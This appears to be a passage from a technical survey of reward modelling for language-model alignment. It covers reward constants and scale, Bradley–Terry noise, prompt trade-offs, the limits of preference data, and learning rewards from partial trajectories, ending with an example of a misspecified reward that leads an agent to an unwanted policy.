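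The per-prompt constants do matter when developers use reward models to select training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this by subtracting from each score the reward model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. But when they kept the top 30 percent of a pool of rated responses, the average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had learned only from comparisons, and their constants were informative even though the training objective did not determine them.

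The constants also matter if a designer applies any nonlinear transformation to the reward, according to *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 1, and the designer replaces each reward r with −ln(1 + e^(−r)) so that improvements to already good responses count for less. The new rewards differ by 0.38. If the free constant had been 5 higher, making the original rewards 5 and 6, the new rewards would differ by only 0.004.

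Scale matters because training includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)e^(r(y)/τ)

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose π₀ gives the best response a probability of 1 percent, and its reward is 2 higher than that of every alternative. With τ = 1, training raises its probability to 7 percent. If all rewards are five times as large, it rises to 99.5 percent. Only the ratio of the reward scale to τ matters, so Pitis calls it redundant to tune both.

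The scale of a Bradley–Terry model depends on how consistently people made the comparisons. If their choices become noisier, so that β halves, the learned reward differences also halve and the trained model stays closer to the original. How far training moves the model therefore depends partly on how often people contradict their own earlier choices, which may have little to do with how much better the preferred responses are.

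### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model that improves on one prompt may get worse on another, so a developer needs to know which change matters more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if preferences over whole models satisfy the vNM axioms, they determine the reward r up to a positive scale factor shared by all prompts and an arbitrary additive constant for each prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine such a reward only if they put every prompt on the same scale.

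Rankings without noise cannot show how much more one prompt matters to a developer than another. The proof of Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second. Both rank the responses to each prompt identically, so they supply the same data. Any algorithm that uses only these data must choose the same model for both developers, even though it is the wrong model for one of them.

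Noisy comparisons avoid the theorem if β is the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it is. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. If 99 percent of people make each choice, Bradley–Terry assigns both the same difference in reward, ln 99, or about 4.6. Datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which doesn't show how often people would choose each one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a separate noise level for each prompt. Multiplying a prompt's reward differences and its noise level by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so fixing the scale requires other information, such as how much better one response is than another.

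Whitfill and Slocum proposed asking people how much they would pay for each improvement. To test this, they collected more than 25,000 answers from five people and compared training on those answers with training on rankings alone.

| Experiment | Measure | Rankings | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two models that differ on three prompts | Picks the model the person prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
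| Full training, real judgments | Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Full training, real judgments | Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Full training, real judgments | Same, stylistic differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Full training, real judgments | Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on the amounts people said they would pay made the model better where people cared more and worse on style, as one would expect if training has to trade one prompt against another. In a further experiment with simulated judgments, training on amounts raised the average reward 50 percent higher than training on rankings did. The labels in that experiment were exact reward differences, so it shows how much the information helps but not whether people can provide it. In the real data, people only stated what they would pay, and their agreement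 on a small set of shared examples was about 67 percent.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate how much utility training can lose by using only rankings. They treat a language model as a set of strategies and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The model cannot distinguish all prompts, so it must sometimes use one strategy for many of them. A strategy that is good on all of those prompts but never the best on any may have the highest total utility and still lose in the rankings to one that often wins narrowly. They prove that for any algorithm that uses only rankings, there are utility functions for which the best achievable utility exceeds the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much typical training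 loses.

### Comparisons of unfinished trajectories

People usually compare short clips of behavior rather than complete runs, so they may judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, distinguish three scores a person might use. The partial return counts only the rewards in the clip. The cumulative advantage adds up how much each action loses compared with the best available one. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the rewards the person expects after the last state. In the small MDP, the scores differ on how "short" compares with "long, stopping at M".

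| Score | "Short" | "Long", stopping at M | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 5 | 0 | "Short" |
| Cumulative advantage | −0.5 | 0 | "Long" |
| Bootstrapped return | 5 | 5.5 | "Long" |

Most reward learning assumes the person uses the partial return. If the person uses the bootstrapped return instead, the program infers that "long" itself has a reward of 5.5. It then adds the final rewards, which also average 5.5, and values the long route at 11. Even if the reward for "short" rose to 7, the agent would take the long route, against the person's wishes.

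The cumulative advantage works if the person understands the environment, because the advantage function is a shaped copy of the reward. But suppose the person believes that the long route is lucky 90 percent of the time and so values M at 9.9. A program that uses the true odds, and treats the person as knowing them, can explain these choices only by raising the final rewards until they average 9.9 at even odds, so the inferred reward absorbs the person's false belief.

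Marklund and Van Roy propose learning a reward r and a separate value V for a fragment's last state, so that a person's false belief about what comes next affects V and not r. The program can tell r and V apart because V cancels when two fragments end in the same state. Their theorem assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries of endless trajectories, and that the person prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. Under these two axioms, some pair (r, V) represents the preferences over fragments, and the r in any such pair represents the preferences over lotteries, even if the imagined future is wrong.

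They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who had the same goal. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The program recovered the same reward function from both. With rewards between 0 and 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state fragments to reduce the typical error to 0.1. The simulated people followed the assumed choice model exactly, but real people may not.

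*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful it can be to assume that people judge by the partial return. If they instead judge by the bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, a program that makes this assumption learns the value function in place of the reward, up to a constant. In the paper's example, the agent must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, and then spends a long time in a waiting state before it can try again.

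Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 20. The best policy earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the program assigns the intermediate state a reward of just 1 because people value being there. Under that reward, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while going on to the goal earns only 21/102 (about 0.21). The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Potential shaping would not have caused this error, because with γ = 1 it adds nothing when the agent stays where it is.
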